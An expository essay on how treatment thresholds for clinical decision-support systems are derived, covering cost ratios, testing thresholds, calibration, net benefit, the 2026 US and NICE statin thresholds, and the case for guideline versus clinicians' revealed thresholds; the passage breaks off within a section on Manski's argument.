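# Should clinical AI follow guideline thresholds or clinicians' revealed treatment thresholds?

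## How a treatment threshold is calculated

Clinical decision-support systems are computer programs that help clinicians decide whom to test and whom to treat. Many of them estimate a probability, such as the chance that a patient has a particular disease, and then turn it into a recommendation. To do that, the program needs a treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm on average. Physicians worked out how to calculate such thresholds in the 1970s. The calculation requires medical facts and a judgement of how bad it is to miss a case compared with treating someone unnecessarily. Professional bodies make that judgement when they write guidelines, and clinicians make it in their daily decisions, not always in the same way. People disagree about which of them an AI system should follow, and the disagreement is hard to understand without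 knowing how the threshold is calculated.

Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and a model estimates that he has a 12% chance of bacterial pneumonia. No further test is available, so the doctor must either give him antibiotics or send him home without them. If the doctors at this hospital think missing a pneumonia is nine times as bad as giving a needless course of antibiotics, their threshold is 10%, and he gets the drug. If the doctors at another hospital think it is five times as bad, their threshold is about 17%, and he goes home without it. Neither group is wrong about the facts. They differ only in their cost ratio, which is how many times worse they judge a missed case to be than an unnecessary intervention.

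A system that recommends antibiotics for this man treats a missed pneumonia as more than about seven times as bad as a needless prescription, because at a 12% risk the odds against pneumonia are 88 to 12. A system that advises against antibiotics implies a lower ratio. The developers may never have discussed the ratio, but either recommendation implies a judgement about it. Showing the doctor only the 12% leaves that judgement to the doctor. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a cancer model that returns a risk of 40% to show that no one can use the model to make a decision without knowing whether 40% is high or low.

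### From four outcomes to one number

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the basic derivation of the treatment threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) lists its assumptions. The patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to decide whether to treat while still unsure of the diagnosis. Treatment carries a risk for everyone who gets it but benefits only those who have the illness.

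That leaves four possible outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the value of each (its "utility") as U1 for a sick patient who gets treatment, U2 for a well patient who gets it, U3 for a sick patient who goes without and U4 for a well patient who goes without. If p is the probability of disease, then:

Expected value of treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

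Expected value of not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Now let B stand for the benefit of treating the sick, U1 − U3, and H for the harm of treating the well, U4 − U2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treating is the better bet whenever this is positive. It equals zero when the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), equal H/B, and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

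p* = H / (H + B)

The treatment threshold p* = H / (B + H) can also be written as p* = 1 / (1 + B/H). B is what a sick patient loses when the doctor misses the disease, H is what a well patient loses through needless treatment, and B/H is the cost ratio. A cost ratio of 1:1 gives a threshold of 50%, 5:1 gives about 17%, and 9:1 gives 10%. A marginal patient is one whose probability of disease is close to p*, so the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between treating and not treating them.

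The formula can also be used in reverse: any threshold t, however it was chosen, implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless treatment. For example, recommending treatment at a risk of 25% or higher implies that one missed case is as bad as three needless treatments.

B and H are both differences between outcomes, which is easy to overlook. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Each outcome is scored by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that is found and treated, 5 for a benign tumour that is removed unnecessarily, and 0 for a benign tumour left in place. The benefit of finding a cancer, B, is 95 − 15 = 80. Using 95 instead would ignore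 the women who die or become severely ill despite treatment, and would give a ratio of B to H of 19:1. The harm of unnecessary surgery, H, is 5 − 0 = 5, so the correct ratio is 16:1 and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

Deciding what to include in B and H is harder than the algebra. Deaths and side effects presumably belong, but including money is more contentious. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, convert gains and losses of healthy life into money, then subtract the price of treatment from the benefit to patients with the disease and add it to the harm to those without it. If a drug's price doubles, its treatment threshold therefore rises even though its medical effects have not changed. Gouvernet and colleagues observe that clinicians are reluctant to let costs influence treatment in this way, and that utilities are hard to measure.

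Small changes in the inputs can move the threshold considerably. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies the formula to the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The threshold is 38% if the assumed probability of a stroke is 2.5%, 29% if it is 3.7%, and 22% if it is 5.5%. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of roughly 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6. The paper compares them with a "naïve" threshold of 50%, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. The same formula underlies recent tests of language models, including *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) and, for emergency triage, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026).

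The derivation treats the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes as separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that they are not separate when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. For preventive drugs, the threshold becomes the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk. The derivation also assumes that decision-makers care only about expected outcomes, whereas in regret-based models they also care about regret.

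### When a test is available

Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the model to a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test and act on the result. The extended model has two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only when the probability falls between them.

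The derivation compares expected losses, and Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, lays it out compactly. Leaving everyone untreated loses B for each sick patient, or p × B on average. Treating everyone loses H for each well patient, or (1 − p) × H. Testing loses something in three places. It misses some of the sick, it sends some of the well for treatment, and the test itself may hurt or cost something, a quantity to label T. Two properties of the test fix the size of the first two losses: its sensitivity (Se), the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity (Sp), the share of well patients who test negative. The expected loss from testing is then:

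p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H + T

Setting this equal to the loss from leaving everyone untreated gives the testing threshold:

[(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

Setting it equal to the loss from treating everyone gives the test-treatment threshold:

[Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

Suppose B is 5 and H is 1, the same 5:1 ratio that *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) adopts for three of its four studies. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a harm of 0.05, so that testing twenty people does as much harm as treating one person needlessly. The testing threshold is (0.2 + 0.05)/(0.2 + 4.5) = 0.25/4.7, or about 5%. The test-treatment threshold is (0.8 − 0.05)/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.75/1.3, or about 58%. The doctor should therefore test when the probability of disease is between about 5% and 58%, whereas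 without a test there would be a single treatment threshold of about 17%.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain where the edges of the band come from. Leave the harm of the test aside for a moment. At the testing threshold, a positive result lifts the patient's probability exactly to the treatment threshold. For anyone who starts lower, even a positive result would leave treatment unjustified, so the test cannot change what the doctor does. At the other edge a negative result brings the probability down exactly to the treatment threshold, and for anyone who starts higher the doctor would treat regardless. In the example those edges lie at 4.3% and 61.5%, and the harm of the test pulls them in to 5.3% and 57.7%. A more harmful test pulls them in further. Once T passes about 0.58, a little over half the harm of a needless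 treatment, the band closes and nobody should have the test.

The man with the cough, at 12%, falls well inside the band in which the 5:1 doctors would test. A positive result raises his probability to about 38%, and a negative result lowers it to below 2%. The 9:1 doctors would test him too, since their band runs from about 3% to 44%, and both groups would treat him only if the result was positive. With a decent test, their different values don't affect this patient's care, but they do affect the care of others. At 4%, only the 9:1 doctors would test, and at 50% they would treat straight away while the 5:1 doctors would test first.

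Emergency physicians have applied the method to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The protocol of a French trial, *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, cites a calculation by Pauker and Kassirer's method that sets the testing threshold for the D-dimer blood test at a 1.8% probability of embolism. Below that probability, a positive result would lead to a CT scan that would do more harm than good. In 2004 Kline and colleagues built an eight-item checklist to identify patients below the threshold. Among patients who met all eight criteria and whom doctors already considered low-risk, 1.4% had a clot. That estimate is below the threshold, but its confidence interval, 0.5% to 3%, extends above it.

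### Why a good ranking does not settle where to cut

Developers of predictive models often report one main figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the condition above those who do not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX in 894 women with ovarian tumours, which is very good.

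Ranking patients by risk does not determine which of them to treat. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would be advised against advanced surgery. Dividing by 100 destroys the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a hundred women each a risk of 30%, about thirty of them have cancer. The threshold formula relies on calibration because it compares p* with a probability, and a score that merely rises with risk cannot replace that probability.

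The problem also occurs in practice. Among those 894 women, surgeons found 23% more cancers than ADNEX had predicted, so its probabilities were too low on average. Doctors who operated at a displayed risk of 10% were in effect waiting for a true risk somewhat above 10%. Van Calster and colleagues found that, at a ratio of 9:1, a displayed threshold of 6% minimised total harm, whereas the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated model would have been 10%.

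Even when a model ranks patients well and its probabilities are well calibrated, someone still has to choose the threshold. Each threshold gives the model a different operating point, which is its sensitivity paired with its false-alarm rate (the share of patients without the disease whom it flags). Wynants and colleagues tabulated ADNEX's performance at a series of thresholds, using data in which 41% of the women had cancer. The cost ratios below are calculated from the formula.

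| Threshold | Cost ratio | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16:1 | 98% | 39% |
| 10% | 9:1 | 97% | 30% |
| 20% | 4:1 | 93% | 20% |
| 31% | 2.2:1 | 88% | 15% |
| 41% | 1.4:1 | 83% | 12% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 76% | 10% |

All six rows describe the same model, with the same AUROC. In the top row, it misses 2 of every 100 cancers and flags 39 of every 100 women with benign tumours. In the bottom row, it misses 24 and flags 10. Wynants and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to speak of "the" sensitivity of a risk model.

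Statistical software can choose a threshold by a fixed rule, such as minimising errors. The 31% threshold gives the fewest errors in this dataset, but a developer who picks it for that reason has valued a missed cancer at about two needless operations, very likely without noticing. Another common rule maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly puts the best threshold at the prevalence of the disease, here 41%. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries what range would be reasonable for ADNEX, the answers ran from 5% to 40%, so 41% is just above the range those clinicians would accept. Such rules are also unstable, since a new sample from the same population can produce a different "optimal" threshold.

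The 1980 testing formulas take sensitivity and specificity as fixed, which is right for a test that can only come out positive or negative. But many tests return a number, and McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) had already noted that a physician can move the cut-off on such a test to suit the purpose. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan (2026) shows that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A model that ignores this and treats the test as simply positive or negative sets the testing threshold too high, the test-treatment threshold too low, or both. The range of probabilities in which testing looks worthwhile is then too narrow, and the model recommends too little testing.

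Choosing the cut-off to suit the patient can widen the range of probabilities over which a test is useful. Suppose the test in the earlier example returns a score, and its sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 apply at the usual cut-off. At a stricter cut-off, the sensitivity might be 0.6 and the specificity 0.97. For a patient with a 4% probability of disease, the usual cut-off produces too many false alarms to justify testing, but the stricter one produces few, so the testing threshold drops from about 5% to under 3%. A lenient cut-off with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.5 makes a negative result much more convincing, which raises the test-treatment threshold from 58% to 75%.

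Mungan's result is about the model, and whether doctors test too little in practice is a separate empirical question. The bias disappears where a laboratory reports only "positive" or "negative", because the doctor then has no cut-off to move. But an AI risk model gives a graded result, so anyone who evaluates it at a single fixed cut-off and uses the result in the 1980 formulas will tend to undervalue it.

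### Net benefit

To compare models, or to find out whether a model is worth using at all, one needs a score that takes the cost ratio into account. Net benefit is the usual one. It counts the true positives, subtracts the false positives after weighting them by the odds at the threshold, and divides by the number of patients assessed:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p*/(1 − p*)) / number of patients

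Böttcher and Felder trace the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 valued tornado forecasts by weighing the profit from correct warnings against the loss from false ones. Vickers and Elkin introduced it for evaluating medical prediction models in 2006. Vickers and colleagues compare it to calculating a trader's profit in two currencies, with the odds at the threshold as the exchange rate between needless interventions and cases found.

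In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with suspected pneumonia, 100 have it. Missing a case is judged five times as harmful as treating a patient who doesn't have pneumonia, so the treatment threshold is 1/6 and each false positive counts for a fifth of a true positive. The model flags 230 patients, 80 with pneumonia and 150 without. Its net benefit is (80 − 150/5)/1,000, or 0.05, which is equivalent to finding 50 cases per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary treatment. Treating everyone would score (100 − 900/5)/1,000, or −0.08, and treating nobody would score zero, so the model does better than both. Accuracy would rank treating nobody above the model, because treating nobody classifies 900 patients correctly, despite missing all 100 cases, and the model classifies 830 correctly.

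In real data, the margin can be smaller. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have scored about 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer and a 10% threshold counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The difference looks larger when expressed as operations avoided. It is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no more cancers missed. Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting the difference this way wherever intervening on everyone is the normal practice.

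Net benefit can rank models and cut-offs only after someone has chosen a cost ratio, which must come from outside the calculation. For an AI system, the ratio may come from a guideline threshold, which is a cut-off published by a professional or public body, or from a revealed threshold, which is the cut-off that best explains the decisions a clinician or group of clinicians has made. The patient, or the hospital or health service that runs the system, can also set the ratio. If none of these sources is used, the ratio comes from a default cut-off, such as 50% or the one that gave the fewest errors in the development data.

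## The case for following guideline thresholds

A hospital that installs a decision-support system needs a cost ratio for it, and a published guideline is the obvious source. Guideline panels have reviewed the trials, which few clinicians have time to do. They publish their threshold, usually with some of their reasons, so a patient group, a rival society or a sceptical doctor can challenge it. Two patients with the same risk get the same advice, whichever clinician is on duty. Auditors can also check a system against a fixed threshold. If the threshold for a drug is a 5% risk and the software starts recommending it only at 8%, the auditor knows that something is wrong.

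Defenders of this approach argue that a threshold a committee deliberately chose and published is safer to build into software than one that nobody can inspect, even if committees can be wrong. Whether patients do better when doctors follow guidelines is a separate, empirical question.

For example, doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins for "primary prevention", which means preventing a first heart attack or stroke. Millions of people have risks close to the treatment cut-off, so moving it by two or three percentage points changes the advice for a sizeable part of a country's population.

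### How a panel reaches a number

A guideline panel starts with trials, which measure how much a treatment reduces risk and how often it does harm. The current US guideline on cholesterol is Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues' *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), which the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association produced with nine other societies. Its writing committee, which included a patient representative, searched the literature in late 2024. Members with ties to industry could not vote on the sections those ties affected. The committee gave each recommendation a class. Class 1 means it recommends the treatment, class 2a means it calls the treatment reasonable, and class 3 means it advises against the treatment.

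Many other panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Panel members rate how certain they are of each effect, then weigh benefits against harms, considering patients' values, cost and whether the advice is fair and workable. Panels that follow GRADE's work on decision thresholds also decide how large an absolute effect must be to count as small, moderate or large, allowing for how much the outcome matters. Ten extra strokes per 1,000 people might count as a large effect, and ten extra cases of mild muscle pain as a trivial one. This makes the value judgement explicit, but the panel must still weigh benefits against harms to get a risk threshold.

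Some guideline panels consider cost when they set thresholds. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England, and its *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) explains how the committee set a cholesterol target for people who already have cardiovascular disease. The committee's economic model combined 34 trials with estimates of hospital admissions avoided, life expectancy, quality of life and drug prices. Adding further drugs to a statin was cost effective for people whose LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, was above 2.2 mmol per litre. A target of 1.8 was not cost effective, and the results were less certain between 2.0 and 2.2. The committee chose 2.0 because it was probably still cost effective and would let more people have treatment. Because the guideline reports both the model's results and the committee's reasons, anyone who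 disagrees with the target can identify the step they dispute.

### The threshold for a preventive drug

For a preventive drug, the probability that matters is the chance of a future event, here a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Call that chance r. If the drug cuts it by a fraction RRR, the relative risk reduction, then treating one person prevents r × RRR events on average. Everyone who takes the drug also runs an extra risk h of a side effect. A weight w expresses how bad the side effect is compared with the event, so a side effect half as bad as a heart attack has a weight of 0.5. Treatment does more good than harm when r × RRR is greater than h × w, which gives:

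Risk threshold = (h × w) / RRR

Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the same formula from the original threshold model by setting the probability of disease to 1, reasoning that everyone at risk already has the predisposition. The formula assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone and that side effects are equally common at every level of risk.

Suppose a statin reduces risk by 25%. The threshold then depends on the two harm figures:

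| Harm risk (h) | Harm weight (w) | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 4% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 1 | 8% |

Among 1,000 people with a 2% risk, 20 would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment. The drug prevents 5 of those events and causes 10 side effects, each half as bad as an event, so the benefit and harm are equal. If the drug instead caused 20 side effects, each as bad as an event, the benefit and harm would be equal at an 8% risk, where it prevents 20 of 80 events. The treatment threshold would then be four times as high, even though the drug still prevents a quarter of events.

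The formula can also be used in reverse to work out what a guideline threshold implies about harm. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) assumes from trial data that statins cut the risk of heart attacks and strokes by 25% and cause diabetes in an extra 1% of users over ten years. If diabetes were the only harm, a 5% threshold would imply that a new case of diabetes is 1.25 times as bad as a heart attack or stroke, which hardly anyone believes. A panel that sets a 5% threshold is presumably also counting muscle pain, the nuisance of a daily pill, the price, or doubts about the evidence at low risk.

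### The statin thresholds now in force

The 2026 US guideline relies on PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate risk from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function and a few other factors. Khan and Eaton summarise the new cut-offs for the American Heart Association in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The panel recommends a statin when the ten-year risk is 5% or more. From 3% to just under 5%, it considers a statin reasonable after the doctor and patient discuss it. Below 3%, it still considers a statin reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL or whose 30-year risk is at least 10%, to reduce their years of exposure to high cholesterol.

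Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a digest of the guideline, gives two reasons for the new ten-year cut-offs. First, in primary-prevention trials, statins did more good than harm once the ten-year event rate reached 3%. Second, PREVENT produces estimates 40% to 50% lower than the equations it replaced, so a 3% cut-off on PREVENT covers about as many adults as a 5% cut-off did on the old equations. This second reason is an argument for continuity, and it is persuasive only if the old cut-off covered about the right number of adults. According to EBSCO's *Top Takeaways Updated ACC/AHA Guideline*, the broader thresholds rest mainly on one large meta-analysis of earlier trials, and on no new trials.

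In the UK, NICE tells doctors to offer a statin when the ten-year risk is 10% or more on QRISK3, the British risk calculator. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the American 5% because the two calculators count different events. PREVENT covers heart attacks and strokes, while QRISK3 also includes angina and transient ischaemic attacks ("mini-strokes"), so the same person can score higher on QRISK3.

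The committee kept the 10% risk threshold because uptake was low, even though it found that statins are also cost effective below 10% and agreed that wider use would prevent more heart attacks and strokes. A national audit suggested that only about half of the people at 10% or above were on lipid-lowering treatment, and only 60% of those at 20% or above. The committee thought that treating more of the people already at or above 10% would achieve more than lowering the threshold. It also told doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient makes an informed choice to take one, or if the score may understate the risk.

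NICE's 10% is therefore not strictly a treatment threshold, because the committee never concluded that a statin does more harm than good at 9%. Putting 10% into the formula, with the same 25% and 1%, would wrongly imply that the committee considers diabetes 2.5 times as bad as a heart attack or stroke. A developer who copies a guideline threshold needs to know what the panel meant it to achieve. NICE does not know whether doctors are failing to offer statins or patients are refusing them. If doctors are failing to offer them, software that prompts the offer would weaken the case for keeping the guideline threshold at 10%.

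### Why a threshold belongs to its risk equation

Before 2026, US doctors estimated risk with the pooled cohort equations, which date from 2013, and the main cut-off was 7.5%. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* reports that these equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%. A person with a displayed risk of 7.5% therefore had a true risk between 4.2% and 5.4%, so the old threshold was in effect already close to 5%.

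The American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT risk equations in 2023. According to an accompanying scientific statement, doctors could use them within the existing guidelines, which would have meant applying the old 7.5% treatment threshold to much lower risk estimates. Diao, Shi and colleagues calculated that the number of US adults taking a statin or eligible for one would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million, a drop of 14.3 million. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, put the drop at 17.3 million. They included 4.1 million people who were already taking statins, whereas Diao, Shi and colleagues counted current users as eligible under either equation. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that, at Vanderbilt's primary care clinics, the switch cut eligibility by 78.2% among patients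 not yet on a statin.

The switch would reduce statin use even though nobody's health had changed and no panel had decided that heart attacks matter less. Diao, Shi and colleagues projected that this reduction would lead to 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and 57,800 fewer new cases of diabetes. On those figures, the switch would be an improvement only if a case of diabetes were more than 1.3 times as bad as a heart attack or stroke.

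The 2026 panel adopted PREVENT and lowered the main cut-off from 7.5% to 5%. In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two changes. Using PREVENT with the old cut-off would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group that takes statins or should be offered them. Lowering the cut-off to 5% brought back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. Their 10.4 million is lower than the 2024 estimates, probably in part because the new guideline covers people aged 76 to 79, whom the old risk thresholds left out. HCPLive (2025) reports that 4% on PREVENT corresponds most closely to 7.5% on the old equations, so keeping the group the same size would have required a cut-off below 5%.

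The preventive formula requires the risk a person would face without treatment, and PREVENT's estimates may be too low for that. Some people in the data used to build its equations started statins during the study period, which reduced their heart attacks and strokes. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, point out that PREVENT's developers did not fully account for this. ConsultantLive's *Pooled Cohort Equations Outperform PREVENT in Predicting ASCVD Risk Without Statins* reports their main result, that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who stayed off statins and the older equations came closer. If Lee and colleagues are right, a displayed 5% means a true untreated risk above 5%, and the panel's threshold is effectively higher than its stated value.

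Anyone who builds a guideline threshold into software therefore has to update the equation and the cut-off together. An auditor who checks only that the code contains the 7.5% cut-off would miss the mistake Diao, Shi and colleagues warned about, because that cut-off was meant for a different equation.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that panels rarely state their values. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that many guideline panels on preventing repeat blood clots class a five-year recurrence risk of 3% or less as low, 15% as intermediate and more than 30% as high, without making clear how they arrived at those figures. They calculated a threshold themselves for the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. In the trial they used, the drug cut recurrences by 81% and raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile above a 5.9%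 risk of recurrence over the 6 to 12 months of the trial. If a bleed is three-quarters as bad, which is closer to what most patients think, the threshold is 4.4%. The one notable exception they found was the American College of Chest Physicians, which reviewed research on patients' values for the ninth edition of its antithrombotic guidelines and then gave serious bleeds and repeat clots equal weight.

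Defenders of guideline thresholds can reply that individual doctors state their values even less often, and that anyone can work out roughly what a published threshold implies. This is a fair reply for the US statin threshold but not for NICE's 10%, where the calculation is misleading and only the committee's written explanation shows its reasoning. Critics have much less to examine when a cut-off is published without the reasoning behind it.

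Different analysts can also reach different cut-offs for the same drug. Diao, Shi and colleagues note that some organisations set more cautious statin thresholds, partly because statins raise the risk of diabetes. If statins cut the risk of heart attack and stroke by 25%, a 5% threshold implies that the harms of treating 100 people are as bad as 1.25 heart attacks or strokes. An analyst who thought side effects were more common or worse might put the figure at 2.5, which gives a threshold of 10%. Better trials could narrow that gap by showing how often statins cause each side effect, but they could not settle how much each one matters. The US panel's 5% is therefore defensible, although the evidence does not require it, and a hospital that adopts it also adopts the panel's value judgements.

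A developer who accepts those values still has to decide what counts as following the guideline. Diao, Buckley and colleagues found that 3.0 million fewer adults qualify for treatment than before under the class 1 recommendations alone, but 20.8 million more qualify when the class 2 recommendations are included, mostly because of the 30-year criterion. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 25 million more. A third analysis, led by Timothy Anderson, found that 56.6% of US adults aged 30 to 79 are now eligible, and Patient Care Online (2026) notes that most of the newly eligible have a ten-year risk below 3%. Anderson, who also sat on the guideline's writing committee, calls treatment in this grey zone "a preference-based decision" in ConsultantLive's *Millions of New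 Patients Eligible for Statins Under 2026 AHA/ACC Guidelines* (2026).

A system that followed the panel's advice faithfully would recommend a statin at a risk of 5% or more, prompt a conversation where the panel calls treatment reasonable, and otherwise advise on diet and exercise. Showing "statin recommended" to everyone in the middle group would turn a suggestion to discuss treatment into an instruction, and showing nothing below 5% would omit part of the panel's advice. But a system with all three responses would lack the single fixed cut-off that made guidelines attractive to auditors, who would have to check each boundary separately.

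Whether a guideline threshold treats like patients alike also depends on the equation. PREVENT leaves out race, which the old equations included. At the class 1 threshold, the share of Black adults who qualified for treatment fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for White adults. There were good reasons to drop race, and doing so is not unfair in itself, but validation data cited by Diao, Shi and colleagues show that PREVENT underestimates risk more for Black adults than for White adults. Two people with the same displayed risk may therefore have different true risks, so the same cut-off can hold them to different thresholds of true risk. Researchers could find this problem because the equations and thresholds are public, which is a point in the guideline's favour.

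Guidelines are weakest when a patient has several conditions at once. A panel that writes a guideline for one disease sets its threshold for a typical patient with that disease, and a 78-year-old woman with severe lung disease who already takes nine drugs isn't typical. Suppose that drug interactions raise her risk of a statin side effect from 1% to 2%. Suppose also that she may well die of her lung disease before the statin has its full effect, so it would prevent 15% of her heart attacks and strokes instead of 25%. If she minds the side effect as much as a heart attack or stroke, her treatment threshold rises from 4% to about 13%. Any guidelines for her other conditions would also have been written for a typical patient.

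Guideline panels know about this problem. NICE tells doctors to consider other illnesses, other medicines, frailty and life expectancy before starting a statin, and says that applying its guideline is not mandatory. A defender of guideline thresholds can therefore treat the published number as a default and ask doctors to record why they depart from it. That is sensible, but software that contains only the number cannot adjust it for a patient. NICE also doesn't say how far each factor should move the threshold, so the doctor treating the woman with lung disease has to decide.

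## The case for following clinicians' own thresholds

The doctor treating the 78-year-old woman with lung disease may know that she already skips some of her nine drugs, that she spent most of last winter in hospital, and that she fears muscle weakness more than a heart attack. No statin guideline covers all of this. Doctors adjust for such details every day, and people who want AI systems to follow clinicians' own thresholds argue that those decisions contain judgements about benefit and harm that no committee has written down. They add that the doctor's view of the harms should count because the doctor has to answer for the decision.

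There is good evidence that doctors notice things a score misses. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding from the gut. Guidelines use a nine-input score and classify patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. Among patients with the same score, the ones doctors admitted were usually more likely to need urgent treatment, die or come back to hospital, so the doctors were using information that the score lacked.

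On average, though, a simple cut-off on the score produced fewer errors than the doctors. The doctors caught 99% of the patients who went on to have one of these outcomes, and correctly sent home 24% of the others. Admitting everyone who scored 2 or more would have caught 98% and correctly sent home 33%. Per 1,000 patients, that rule would miss roughly 4 more patients who have one of these outcomes and avoid about 50 needless admissions. The doctors' decisions were therefore better only if a missed patient is at least a dozen times as bad as a needless admission. Many emergency doctors would say so, and Alur and colleagues note that under the guidelines such rules should catch at least 99%.

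Clinicians also know how much work their hospital can handle. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, developers show the clinical team how a model would perform at several thresholds and let the team choose. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts death and prompts a referral to palliative care. One threshold produces about 7 alerts a month and finds 19% of the patients who will die, while another produces about 49 and finds 75%. A team that can see only ten patients a month could not follow up most of the 49 alerts, so the first threshold would suit it better even though it misses more patients.

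Doctors may also stop paying attention to a system that alerts far from the point where they would act. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. For medication alerts the rate can exceed 90%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. If doctors ignore alerts set at a lower threshold, a higher threshold that they respect may help more patients.

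### Manski's argument

The economist Charles Manski makes the argument from information precise in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty* (2017). He imagines a clinician with "rational expectations", who can't foresee what will happen to a particular patient but knows the true probability of each outcome for patients with the characteristics the clinician can observe. The guideline uses only some of those characteristics. Manski also assumes that the clinician and the guideline developers both want what is best for patients.

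Suppose a guideline puts 1,000 patients in one group with an average risk of 8%, and the treatment threshold is 10%, which means that missing one case does as much harm as nine needless treatments. The guideline recommends treating none of them. Eighty have the disease, so the harm equals that of 720 needless treatments. A clinician who examines the patients can see that half have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 14%, and treats only the second half. That misses 10 cases, which equal 90 needless treatments, and treats 430 people needlessly, for a total of 520. If the extra information had been worthless, the clinician could have ignored it and followed the guideline. A clinician who predicts well from more information can therefore never do worse than a rule that uses less.

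Manski gives the real example of a breast cancer risk calculator that some guidelines use. Its inputs include how many of a woman's close relatives have had breast cancer, but not how many close relatives she has. Having two affected sisters out of two presumably implies a different risk from having two out of six. The calculator also leaves out heavy drinking and cancer in more distant relatives. One US guideline recommends more than routine surveillance once the calculated five-year risk reaches 1.7%. A doctor could adjust both the risk estimate and the threshold for the individual patient.

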